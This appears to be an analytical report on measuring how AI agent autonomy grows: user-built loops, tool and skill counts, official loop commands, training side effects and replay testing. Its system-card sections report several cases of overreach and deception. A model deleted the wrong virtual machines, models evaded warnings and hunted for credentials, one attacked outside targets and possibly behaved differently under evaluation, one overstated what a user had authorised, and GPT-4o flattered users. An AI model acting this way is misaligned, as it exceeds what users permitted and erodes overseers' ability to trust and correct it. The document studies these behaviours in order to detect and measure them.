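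Planting a known error in an agent's work tests users' attention separately from the agent's quality. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its paid testers' sessions, they caught it less often late in a session than early on. The command was equally dangerous at both points, so a better agent can't explain the decline. Repeating the test on the same users over several months would show whether attention also declines with experience.

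To separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time, a company with a waiting list can randomly choose who gets access in January and who gets it in April. Any difference in how much the two groups supervise the AI on a given day in June should then come from the first group's three extra months of experience, provided that similar people drop out of each group.

### What controls do to an association

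Without an experiment, researchers can compare users who are alike in measurable ways. Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions shows how much such comparisons can matter. A classifier rated the user's expertise in each session on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The scale measures knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

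Prompts from experts led to far more work than prompts from novices. Much of the gap disappeared when Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After the adjustment, each step up in expertise was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more text per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more text.

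| Per prompt | Novice | Expert | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions | 5 | 12 | 140% | about 41% |
| Words of output | 600 | 3,200 | 433% | about 63% |

Whether the adjusted gap is the right one to use depends on the question. If experts delegate more because they take on more valuable projects, adjusting for value removes part of the effect of expertise. The 41% is better for the narrower question of whether an expert delegates more than a novice on the same sort of task.

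Even that estimate may be too high. The classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely users wrote their instructions, and a precise prompt might lead to more actions regardless of the writer's expertise. The controls also omit users' willingness to take risks.

Controls don't always shrink a gap by this much. In the March Economic Index, Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points among people doing the same tasks, and about four after also adjusting for model, purpose and country. So the June result is no basis for estimating how much the auto-approve curve would flatten after similar adjustments.

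The June study also can't show whether people delegate more as they become more expert. It covers about 235,000 people, with an average of 1.7 sessions each, so it mostly compares different people with one another.

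## Loops and tools that users and other companies build

Autonomy can also rise because people outside an AI company write software around its model. With API access and a short script, a programmer can turn a chat model into an agent while the model and the company's own products stay the same. A typical script works like this:

1. The script sends the model a task and a list of available tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands.
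2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If the model returns a tool call, the script runs the tool.
4. The script adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which otherwise has no memory of the earlier steps.
5. The script repeats steps 2 to 4 until a condition holds. For example, the model may return a final answer, the program's tests may pass, or the script may reach a limit of 50 steps.

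Claude Code and Codex contain similar loops, but in a homemade script the programmer sets the conditions. If she raises the limit from 50 steps to 1,000, or deletes the line that asks for her approval before a command runs, the agent gains autonomy that day, even though the model's developer has made no decision and may not notice the change.

Outside software can also limit an agent's freedom. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

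### The Ralph loop

People can also put a loop around a finished product. One popular version is Ralph, which takes its name from a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its simplest form as one line of Bash, a language for controlling a computer:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The first part repeats everything after it. The middle reads a file of instructions and passes them to Claude Code. When Claude Code exits, the line starts it again with the same instructions. The loop has no stopping condition, so it continues until someone ends it or the user's allowance runs out.

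An agent given the same instructions repeatedly can make progress because the files change between runs. On each run, it reads a to-do list, picks the most important item, writes the code, runs the tests and updates the list. Each run also starts with an empty context window, which holds the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Huntley considers starting empty essential because results get worse as the window fills.

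A person may still supervise the loop. While using Ralph to build a programming language, Huntley watched the output for bad habits and adjusted the instructions. He also warns users that they will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't work. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes leaving a loop alone for six hours to tidy up a codebase, after an hour spent preparing the standards it should follow. His team liked the result but never merged it, because it conflicted with other changes. He now runs such loops once a night and merges one small improvement at a time, deliberately reducing how much the agent does before a person checks its work.

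### Where loops disappear from the data

Many loops should be easy for a company to recognise because the same instructions arrive again seconds after the last run ended, at all hours, without the pauses that typing causes. But the published indicators leave out scripted use or weight it inaccurately.

When a script makes 400 API requests overnight, Anthropic receives 400 requests with no reliable link between them. An analyst could try to match them, since consecutive requests usually repeat much of the same conversation, but a script can shorten the history or split the job among subagents. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic instead scored individual tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the highest-scoring groups look like loops built outside Anthropic, including routine health checks on computer systems (8.0), cryptocurrency trading (7.7) and watching email for urgent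 messages (7.5). The scores don't show how long any of these agents ran, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents with long chains of actions. Suppose 100 customers each run an agent that makes 10 calls a day. One agent scores 8 for autonomy and the other 99 score 4, so the average is 4.04. The customer with the high-scoring agent then runs it in a loop that makes 1,000 calls a day. That agent now makes about half of all calls, and the average rises to 6.0 although the other 99 customers have changed nothing. The new average correctly describes the calls, but it greatly exaggerates the change for a typical customer.

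The Claude Code figures, by contrast, probably understate the level of unattended work. Anthropic's studies of February and June 2026 cover only interactive sessions, and in the June study Anthropic acknowledged that the excluded use is "a substantial share of activity". A loop that feeds Claude Code from a file would most likely be excluded. Johnston and colleagues similarly leave batch scripts out of their runtime measure for Codex, which probably makes the level of unattended work look too low there as well.

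If published figures count only interactive sessions, the error in the trend depends on how fast scripted use grows compared with interactive use. Suppose people run agents unattended for 80 hours in interactive sessions and 20 hours in scripts. If both double, the published figure shows the right growth rate. If each rises to 100 hours, the published figure grows by 25% while the real total doubles. If scripted use grows more slowly than interactive use, the published trend is too steep.

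Work can move into or out of the measured data. Suppose agents work unattended for 200 hours a week in interactive sessions, which the company measures, and 800 in scripts, which it doesn't. The company then adds an official loop command, and users move half of the scripted work to it. Measured hours triple to 600, so a before-and-after chart would make it look as if the command had greatly increased autonomy, even though agents still work 1,000 hours in total.

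### Stein's count of agent tools

Public tools for agents show part of what outsiders build. Stein looked for MCP servers, small programs that each give an agent one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol. He searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of agent tools. He used a Claude model to help narrow 73,338 candidates to 19,388 confirmed servers, which contained the 177,436 tools in his study.

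The model then sorted the tools by whether they read, analyse or act. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from two public registries of software packages. The rise in action tools from 27% to 65% of downloads is calculated from these figures, which cover only 3,854 of the servers. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

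Installation counts can be a poor guide to use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while another may keep one copy for a year and use it constantly. The counts also leave out remote servers and copies already stored on a computer. Stein therefore warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what they use in routine work.

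Stein also had to count one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. In an invented example, people download a search server 1,000 times and a browser server 100 times. The search server has two reading tools, while the browser server has two reading tools and 18 action tools.

| Server | Downloads | Counted uses of reading tools | Counted uses of action tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
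| Browser | 100 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,800 |

Action tools account for 45% of the counted uses, although only 9% of the downloads were of a server with action tools. An agent that installed the browser server just to read web pages would still add 18 uses of action tools to the count. So the 65% doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that change something, and part of the rise could come from the popularity of servers with many action tools.

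The published trend could also understate the rise, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. The trend can therefore change only when people install a different mix of servers. If a calendar server first let agents read events and later let them delete events, the data would either count the deleting tool from the first month or miss it. If servers generally added action tools over time, the true rise was steeper than the published one.

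The starting point is also unreliable because the protocol was new in November 2024. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the early percentages reflect a small group of enthusiasts. The study is still good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents act, because the shift is large and also appears among servers from registered companies. It doesn't show that those agents act with less supervision.

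Those companies' official servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, and action tools' share of downloads from these servers rose from 21% to 71%. Microsoft's tool for controlling a web browser is a widely used example. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have planned the growth of such tools, but much of it follows from product decisions at other large companies.

AI agents increasingly help write the tools too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A person presumably still decided to publish most of these servers, but Stein warns that his method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

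### Separating what a developer supplies from what users make

A developer can learn more than Stein could, because it sees what people use as well as what they install. Johnston and colleagues, for example, report usage data on Codex skills, which are reusable instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts or links to other software. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June.

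They sorted skills into five groups by source. OpenAI includes some with Codex, such as image generation, and distributes others separately, such as one for handling PDF files. Plugin skills come in packages, such as one for working with documents in Google Drive. Custom skills, which OpenAI doesn't distribute, might contain a team's rules for drawing charts. Custom plugin skills run under a plugin that OpenAI recognises but don't match any skill in its catalogue.

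The growth came especially from plugins and custom skills, so both OpenAI's additions and users' own work seem to have contributed. To estimate how much each contributed, OpenAI could plot the sources separately alongside its release dates. A jump in plugin skills after an app update would suggest a product decision. If custom skills grew steadily through months without a relevant release, users would more likely be the cause, though OpenAI made custom skills possible.

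The shares for different sources can't be added, because one person can use several. Suppose 27% of users use any skill, 20% use one from OpenAI and 15% use one of their own. Then 8% must use both, and 7% use only their own. Removing user-made skills would lower the total by only seven points, even though more than half of skill users use them.

Skills aren't a direct measure of autonomy either. Some, such as rules for drawing charts, don't change how much the user supervises the agent. Others replace checks the user used to do by hand, such as opening a changed web page, clicking the buttons and looking for errors. An analyst interested in autonomy would want to count the skills that replace checks separately.

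The same method would work for loops. OpenAI already identifies batch scripts to remove them from its runtime measure, so it could publish separate figures for them. Anthropic could do the same for non-interactive Claude Code sessions. Neither step would require linking API requests, and together they would show whether scripted work is growing faster than the work in the published figures.

### From outside practice to official feature

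AI companies often add features that resemble what outsiders have already built. Stein's example is an unofficial Google Calendar tool from December 2024, about four months before Anthropic's own and about eight before OpenAI's. The companies may have followed outside developers, but a calendar is an obvious thing to connect to an assistant, and both could have planned theirs independently. Stein's data don't include the ready-made connectors in Claude's chat app, so when a user switches to one, that use disappears from the data.

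The history of Ralph gives stronger evidence of influence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Huntley demonstrates Ralph to about 15 programmers |
| July 2025 | Huntley publishes the loop |
| December 2025 | Anthropic releases an official Ralph plugin |
| 7 March 2026 | Anthropic adds `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals |
| 30 April 2026 | OpenAI adds `/goal` to Codex |
| 11–15 May 2026 | Anthropic adds `/goal` to Claude Code |
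| 10 August 2026 | Claude can propose a goal for the user to accept |

The first three rows follow Dex's account. *Ralph Loop*, Anthropic's official page for the plugin, credits the technique by name and lists 196,527 installations. A note in the plugin's code history (mirrored on GitCode) records that the plugin moved from an internal marketplace to the public one, so Anthropic's staff apparently had it before customers did. The date for `/loop` comes from vibecodehq's blog post *Claude Code's /loop Command*.

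The link to the goal commands is less certain. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's command as the company's own version of the Ralph loop. This is an outsider's judgment, but a reasonable one given how the command works. Anthropic (2026) announced its command about two weeks later. Competition with OpenAI could have influenced that release as much as Ralph did, or Anthropic may already have been working on it.

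In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as all tests passing. After each turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude starts another turn without waiting for the user. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* distinguishes this from auto mode, which removes the prompts for individual tools but still lets Claude stop when it considers the work done. A user who combines them can let Claude continue from turn to turn without anyone approving anything.

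The official versions have more ways to stop than Huntley's one-line loop. Claude Code ends the loop if the smaller model judges the goal impossible, and pauses it if Claude goes several turns without using a tool. Codex stops when it has used up its token budget. Moving from a homemade loop to an official one could therefore reduce how much work a user's agent does unattended, even though the official command is meant to increase it.

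Goal commands also make turn duration harder to interpret. Suppose Claude works towards a goal for two hours in 20 rounds of six minutes each. The longest turn is six minutes if the logs count each round as a turn, but two hours if a turn lasts until control returns to the user. Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for each round, so an indicator that followed this usage would miss most of the increase in autonomy.

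Scheduled work creates a similar problem for actions per prompt. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) classifies loops by what the user hands over. Users hand over the decision to stop with `/goal`, and the decision to start with `/loop` or its cloud equivalent, `/schedule`. If a user schedules one prompt to run every hour and each run takes ten actions, the prompt produces 24 runs and 240 actions a day. The indicator shows ten actions per prompt if the company counts every run as a new prompt, but 240 for the first day if it counts only the prompt the user wrote.

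### Whether adoption makes the rise a choice

Once Anthropic offered a plugin that keeps Claude working, further growth in autonomy from that plugin was intended. The earlier growth was the choice of Huntley and the people who copied his loop, not of Anthropic, which may not have known at the time how many people were using it.

This earlier period was short. In July 2025, the month Huntley published the loop, Anthropic announced that some customers were running Claude Code continuously in the background. In the notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic called such uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them. From then on, five months before the plugin, Anthropic could foresee more round-the-clock use and broadly accepted it. Growth in user-built loops after July 2025 is therefore unlikely to be unplanned drift from Anthropic's point of view, unless it far exceeded what the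 company expected.

Some people who use an official command would also have run a loop without it. To identify them, Anthropic could look at each `/goal` user's account activity before May 2026. If the same prompt was already restarting at all hours, the user probably just changed tools. If the account showed only ordinary interactive sessions, the command is more likely to have created the extra autonomy.

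The August change brings loops to people who never looked for one. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), Claude can propose a completion condition, which the user accepts or declines, and can set one directly if the user has already stated the desired outcome. Ralph required someone to write a script and leave it running, but a user can now start a similar process by accepting a suggestion. Growth in autonomy after this change is therefore due more to Anthropic's design than growth in 2025 was.

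### Access restrictions as tests

Huntley notes that Ralph needs a tool without a usage cap. A new cap is therefore a way to test how much unattended work depends on such loops. In a July 2025 notice, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Pro and Max subscribers from late August and estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It mentioned the customers who ran Claude Code around the clock, and also one who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a $200 plan.

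A usage cap that affects few subscribers can still greatly reduce total agent hours. Suppose 5% of subscribers run agents for 100 hours a week and the rest run them for five. The small group accounts for just over half of all agent hours. A weekly cap of 40 hours would cut the total by 31% without affecting the other 95% of subscribers, and the median would stay at five hours. If usage fell like this when the cap took effect, and only among subscribers, that would be strong evidence that a few heavy users had accounted for much of the earlier total. Customers who pay for each API request would be a useful comparison group because the subscription limits don't apply to them.

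The same cap might not change turn duration. Someone who can no longer run an agent all week can still run it for an hour at a time, and might save their allowance for the longest jobs. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration could even rise while total unattended work fell.

Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of agent work costs the user nothing, so people may leave loops running for results they barely value. If autonomy dropped after a price change, the drop would measure how much of that work depended on the old price. The developer chose that price, so the drop wouldn't show that the lost autonomy had been unplanned.

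In 2026 Anthropic also limited the use of third-party tools under its subscriptions. These limits affect outside scaffolds more directly, but their effects are harder to interpret because users can move their work elsewhere. If they move it to Claude Code, the official product's autonomy indicators may rise after the restriction. If they start paying for API access, the same work appears as unlinked requests, and if they switch to another company's model, it leaves Anthropic's data entirely. Following the same accounts across subscriptions and the API would separate the first two cases from a real reduction, but it couldn't distinguish a customer who moved to a competitor from one who stopped using agents.

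Anthropic's best-known data series can't show the effect of the 2025 limits. Its chart of turn duration begins in late September, about a month after the limits were due to start, and covers only interactive sessions. The Economic Index sampled both Claude.ai and API traffic in August and November 2025, but background coding wouldn't appear in the chat conversations, and the API records are single requests that don't show how long an agent ran. The estimate of fewer than 5% is based on subscribers, not the hours their agents ran. A proper test would need weekly agent hours, including scripted use, for affected and unaffected accounts, starting at least a month before each restriction.

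## Side effects of training and of product experiments

Someone who writes a loop or loosens a setting intends to give the agent more freedom. But a developer can also raise autonomy while aiming at something else, such as finished tasks, good ratings or returning customers. Such a rise would be unplanned drift if it were unexpected and lasting.

### How training can discourage questions

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule called the reward rates each attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Suppose a user asks for a report without saying which of two formats she wants, and the model guesses correctly 60% of the time. If the right report earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. If nobody in the training environment can answer questions, asking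 earns nothing because the report never gets written. The model therefore learns to guess, even if nobody at the company wanted it to ask fewer questions.

Adding a simulated user who answers questions can reverse this. If the model succeeds 90% of the time after asking, asking earns more than guessing as long as the penalty for a question is less than 0.3 points. But the model has to try asking before training can reinforce it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for useful questions to the usual reward for a correct answer, but notes that this provides no signal when an attempt contains no question. If training compares groups of eight attempts at each task and the model asks in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups contain no question to reward.

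Training can raise or lower how often a model asks questions, depending on the reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether rewarding outcomes alone can teach a model to ask consistently, so it also rewards the questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) let agents ask a fixed number of questions without penalty. Agents with a larger allowance succeeded more often but asked more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Reinforcement learning can reduce asking when the reward covers finished work and nobody has considered how that affects asking, but the reduction is not inevitable.

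Asking fewer questions can also be an improvement. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that matched GPT-5's success on underspecified software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. The model did this by concentrating on relevant questions that users could answer.

### Whether newer models ask less or do more

Studies of when agents ask users questions mostly show that they fail to ask when they should. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks that each lacked a piece of information, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. The label is odd because every task lacked information, although agents could complete some of the tasks without it.

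The models that did ask tended to ask late, on average 43% of the way through a task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet. In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information about the goal at different points. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised the chance of at least one success in three tries from 40% to 78%, while supplying it halfway through raised the chance only to 44%. More recently, *CONTRA* (2026) reported that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when the method leaves them to decide whether to ask.

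These results fit the idea that training undervalues questions, but they also fit the simpler idea that models are bad at detecting when they lack information. The results compare models from different companies, each at one moment, so they can't show that models now ask fewer questions than before. Showing that would require comparing successive versions from the same developer.

The clearest case of a model doing more than its users asked is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July. OpenAI took coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next turn of the same conversations. A monitoring model then graded their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one example from internal use, a user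 authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat such actions as a problem of authorisation rather than ability. Both versions received the same requests, so the difference between them cannot be due to users becoming more trusting. OpenAI suspects that the new model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. It does not report an experiment that isolates persistence, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle will finish more tasks, sometimes in ways the user never agreed to.

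This still isn't a clear example of drift. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work "while improving autonomy", so it wanted some increase in independence. OpenAI presumably didn't want the overreach, but it measured the overreach before release and accepted it, judging the absolute rates to be low.

GPT-5.6 Sol still asked for confirmation when OpenAI gave it a policy on which computer actions need the user's approval. It scored 0.93 for general confirmations, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.5. The trouble seems to have arisen mostly where no explicit rule applied. OpenAI describes a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

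Some harmful actions are errors in carrying out a step, not signs of greater autonomy. After GPT-5.6's release, The Decoder reported that the model had deleted users' files in a handful of cases, all with full access switched on and no protective sandbox. The model was trying to redirect a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the home directory. An analyst who counted these deletions as overreach would mistake errors for autonomy.

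The next flagship reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, including changes to the mix of data and to the grading during reinforcement learning, which penalises unauthorised actions. In another test, the share of runs in which the model tried to get around a warning fell from 64% to 19%.

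Some of the improvement might come from Astra recognising tests. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for its predecessor. But the gap in serious flags was slightly larger, at 57%, among tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated. Astra could still have recognised some of those tasks as tests without mentioning it, and that could have affected its behaviour.

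Overreach didn't fall everywhere. Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. The UK AI Security Institute also tested it on simulated hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra, too, sometimes acted as if anything the rules didn't mention was allowed. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it.

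Anthropic found its model Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. It also found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

The system cards are good evidence that a new version can go beyond its users' requests more often without its developer wanting that. They are evidence against a steady rise in this behaviour, because OpenAI roughly halved the rate of serious flags within two months. They also measure overreach, which is narrower than autonomy. An agent could work for twice as long and ask half as many questions while staying within what its user authorised.

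### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training that changed a model's behaviour in a way its developer hadn't planned concerns sycophancy rather than autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more likely to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

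The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

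OpenAI's test results before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and began the rollout on 24 April. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

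OpenAI chose every part of the update but did not intend the sycophancy that resulted. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, though nobody expected this update to cause it. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, made the broader point that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects.

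A rise in autonomy could pass the same kind of review. Suppose an update makes an agent ask half as many questions. Testers finish more tasks, wait less and give higher ratings, so every number on the launch report improves. The report would contain a warning only if someone had also counted the questions the agent should have asked.

Such a change might also last longer than GPT-4o's sycophancy did. Users could see the flattery in the replies, and OpenAI acted within days. Users can't see a question that an agent didn't ask, and a wrong guess may surface only weeks later, when someone uses the agent's work. This is an inference from how the two behaviours differ, since nobody has documented an equivalent episode for autonomy.

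### Many small changes

Companies that run products at this scale test a steady stream of small changes and keep the ones that do well. Suppose a coding agent takes ten actions per prompt and the company accepts 20 changes in a year, each of which raises that number by 2%:

10 × 1.02²⁰ ≈ 14.9

Actions per prompt have risen by 49%, although no single change stands out. If each experiment can measure this number only to within 3% either way, each of the 20 reports will show a result that could easily be zero.

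Small effects normally partly cancel out. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower measured autonomy by 2%, the total after 20 changes would typically be within about 9% of where it started, and the chance that all 20 raised it would be about one in a million. A large rise needs something that pushes most of the changes upward. The company's rule for accepting changes could do that. If the company keeps whatever improves retention, and users are more likely to return to an agent that finishes without interrupting them, the rule will favour changes that raise autonomy even though autonomy isn't one of its criteria.

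Changes within a single model update can also interact. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments to training separately, combining them, and then evaluating the combined model. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects, because one change can weaken something that was limiting another.

If none of the reports included actions per prompt, the 49% rise was an unforeseen effect of decisions made for other reasons, and it counts as drift if it lasts. The case is harder if every report listed a 2% rise and a different team approved each one. Each team foresaw and accepted its own part, but perhaps nobody foresaw the total. It seems fair to call the total unplanned, though the company bears more responsibility for it than in the first case, because anyone with the 20 reports could have calculated it.

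The company could measure the total effect of the year's product changes with a long-term holdback group, a random 1% of accounts kept on January's version all year. If those accounts average 10.5 actions per prompt in December and everyone else averages 15.6, the changes raised the number by 49%. The holdback group's rise from 10 to 10.5 must have another cause, such as growing trust. Adding up the results of separate experiments can't replace this comparison, because some effects fade after the test ends and others overlap.

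Keeping an old version running for a year is expensive, especially if it includes an old model, and the people kept on it may leave. If the impatient ones leave first, the remaining users will look more cautious than the original group. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of all the changes, so the company would need the individual experiments to find out which ones mattered. Even if it learned what caused the rise, it still wouldn't know what anyone had expected.

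### Replaying the same requests

Replaying old jobs on successive models with the same tools and instructions can reveal side effects of training as well as gains in capability. To see the side effects, the developer has to count the questions each model asks and the actions it takes beyond the request, as well as its steps. OpenAI's comparisons of its coding models are replay tests for such unrequested actions.

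Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well such tests predict real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, cut each off after a user's message and had another model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replays with the rates after release. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. They predicted the size of the change less reliably. In the worst case, a model pretended to search while using its web browser as a calculator, and did this 21 times as often as predicted.

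Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems, and an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had neither the session nor the code, the rate was 11.6%.

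To measure autonomy, the analyst would need to sort the requests by what is missing from them. The invented results below show why.

| Replayed request | Old version asks | New version asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 20% | 5% |
| The missing detail is in the user's files | 50% | 20% |
| Only the user knows the missing detail | 70% | 60% |

The first two falls are probably improvements, since the new version asks fewer needless questions and may be looking things up for itself. The third is a warning sign, because a model can't find out on its own what only the user knows. An overall score could hide the third fall. If the first and third kinds of request are equally common, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask rises from 75% to 77.5%, even though the new version guesses more often when it should ask. *CLEAT* avoids this problem by reporting both the rate of asking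 about vague requests and the accuracy across vague and clear ones.

The replies in these tests usually end at the user's next turn, so they can be used to count questions but not to compare whole jobs. A version that asks a question at its second step will appear to take two steps, while one that guesses may take 40 steps. Comparing whole jobs requires a simulated user who gives both versions the same answer and lets them continue.

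Old requests also become less representative of current use. People who had learned that last year's model guessed badly may have written long, careful instructions that left it nothing to ask about. With a newer model, they may write one line and hand over a much larger job. Williams and colleagues estimated that, for one release, the change in conversations alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but the errors could be much larger over several years. A developer can limit the problem by running each new version on both the original requests and a recent sample.

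Rare behaviour is easy to miss as well. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Comparing models under "the same instructions" also needs care, because developers often change the instructions and the model together. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting data, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. To tell whether a change came from the training or from the instructions, a developer needs to run both versions with identical instructions, which isolates the effect of training, and also run each with the instructions it shipped with, which shows what users experienced.

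### Stated aims as a benchmark

A replay can show that a new version asks fewer questions, but not whether its developer intended the change. The developer's published aims can help determine that. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. An unexplained fall in Claude's questions about ambiguous tasks would therefore contradict Anthropic's stated aim. Similarly, in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had wanted a more sycophantic model, because its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

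The same fall in questions would be weaker evidence of drift at a company with different aims. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to be more autonomous, and its tests count it as a fault to ask for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. If GPT-5.6 asked fewer questions overall, OpenAI could have intended that, but it could not have intended the model to delete the wrong virtual machines.

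Even Anthropic's aim covers only some of Claude's questions. In Anthropic's sample of completed Claude Code turns, 13% of the stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, 11% were to get approval before acting, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. If users began supplying passwords and access at the start, Claude would stop less often without conflicting with the aim.

Later decisions can also modify an aim. *Claude 4.7 Acts Before Asking* (Pico, 2026), a blog post that draws on an analysis by Willison, reports that in April Anthropic instructed the model Opus 4.7 to try resolving ambiguity with its tools and to ask only if no tool could help. If this is accurate, the recorded cause of a fall in questions that April would be the instructions, not a side effect of training. The instructions are compatible with the earlier aim, because a task is no longer ambiguous once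 Claude has found the answer in a file. A fall in questions that only the user could answer would still be contrary to both.

Neither statement includes a number, so Anthropic could describe almost any rate of asking as consistent with its aim. A numerical target would be much easier to check, such as asking in at least 70% of replayed requests where only the user knows the missing detail.

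## What evidence would show drift that no developer chose

Usage data can look the same whether or not a developer chose the change. Suppose two companies each release a model that asks users half as many questions as the previous one. The first company trained its model to ask less because users had complained about interruptions. The second rewarded finished tasks and never considered the effect on questions, so only its rise is unplanned drift. At both companies, turns get longer by the same amount, and the rise starts when each user adopts the new model. Both companies also find no change among customers on a pinned model, and fewer questions when they replay requests.

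Showing drift requires a causal estimate and a decision record, because usage data can show what caused a rise but not whether the developer intended it. The estimate attributes part of a lasting rise to a particular cause. Without it, the apparent rise may come from a new classifier. The record must date from before anyone knew the effect and show what the developer aimed at and expected, since the company may have wanted the rise. If a new model added four actions per prompt, and thorough records for that model contain no goal or forecast of more actions, the rise is very probably drift.

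### What counts as a decision record

Software companies already keep several documents that can serve as records. A changelog gives the date of a change but rarely its expected effect. A launch review shows what the people who approved a change knew about it. An experiment plan, written before the results arrive, lists what the team hopes to improve and what it will monitor for signs of harm. Training objectives describe the behaviour a reward was meant to encourage, though they may not mention side effects that staff foresaw.

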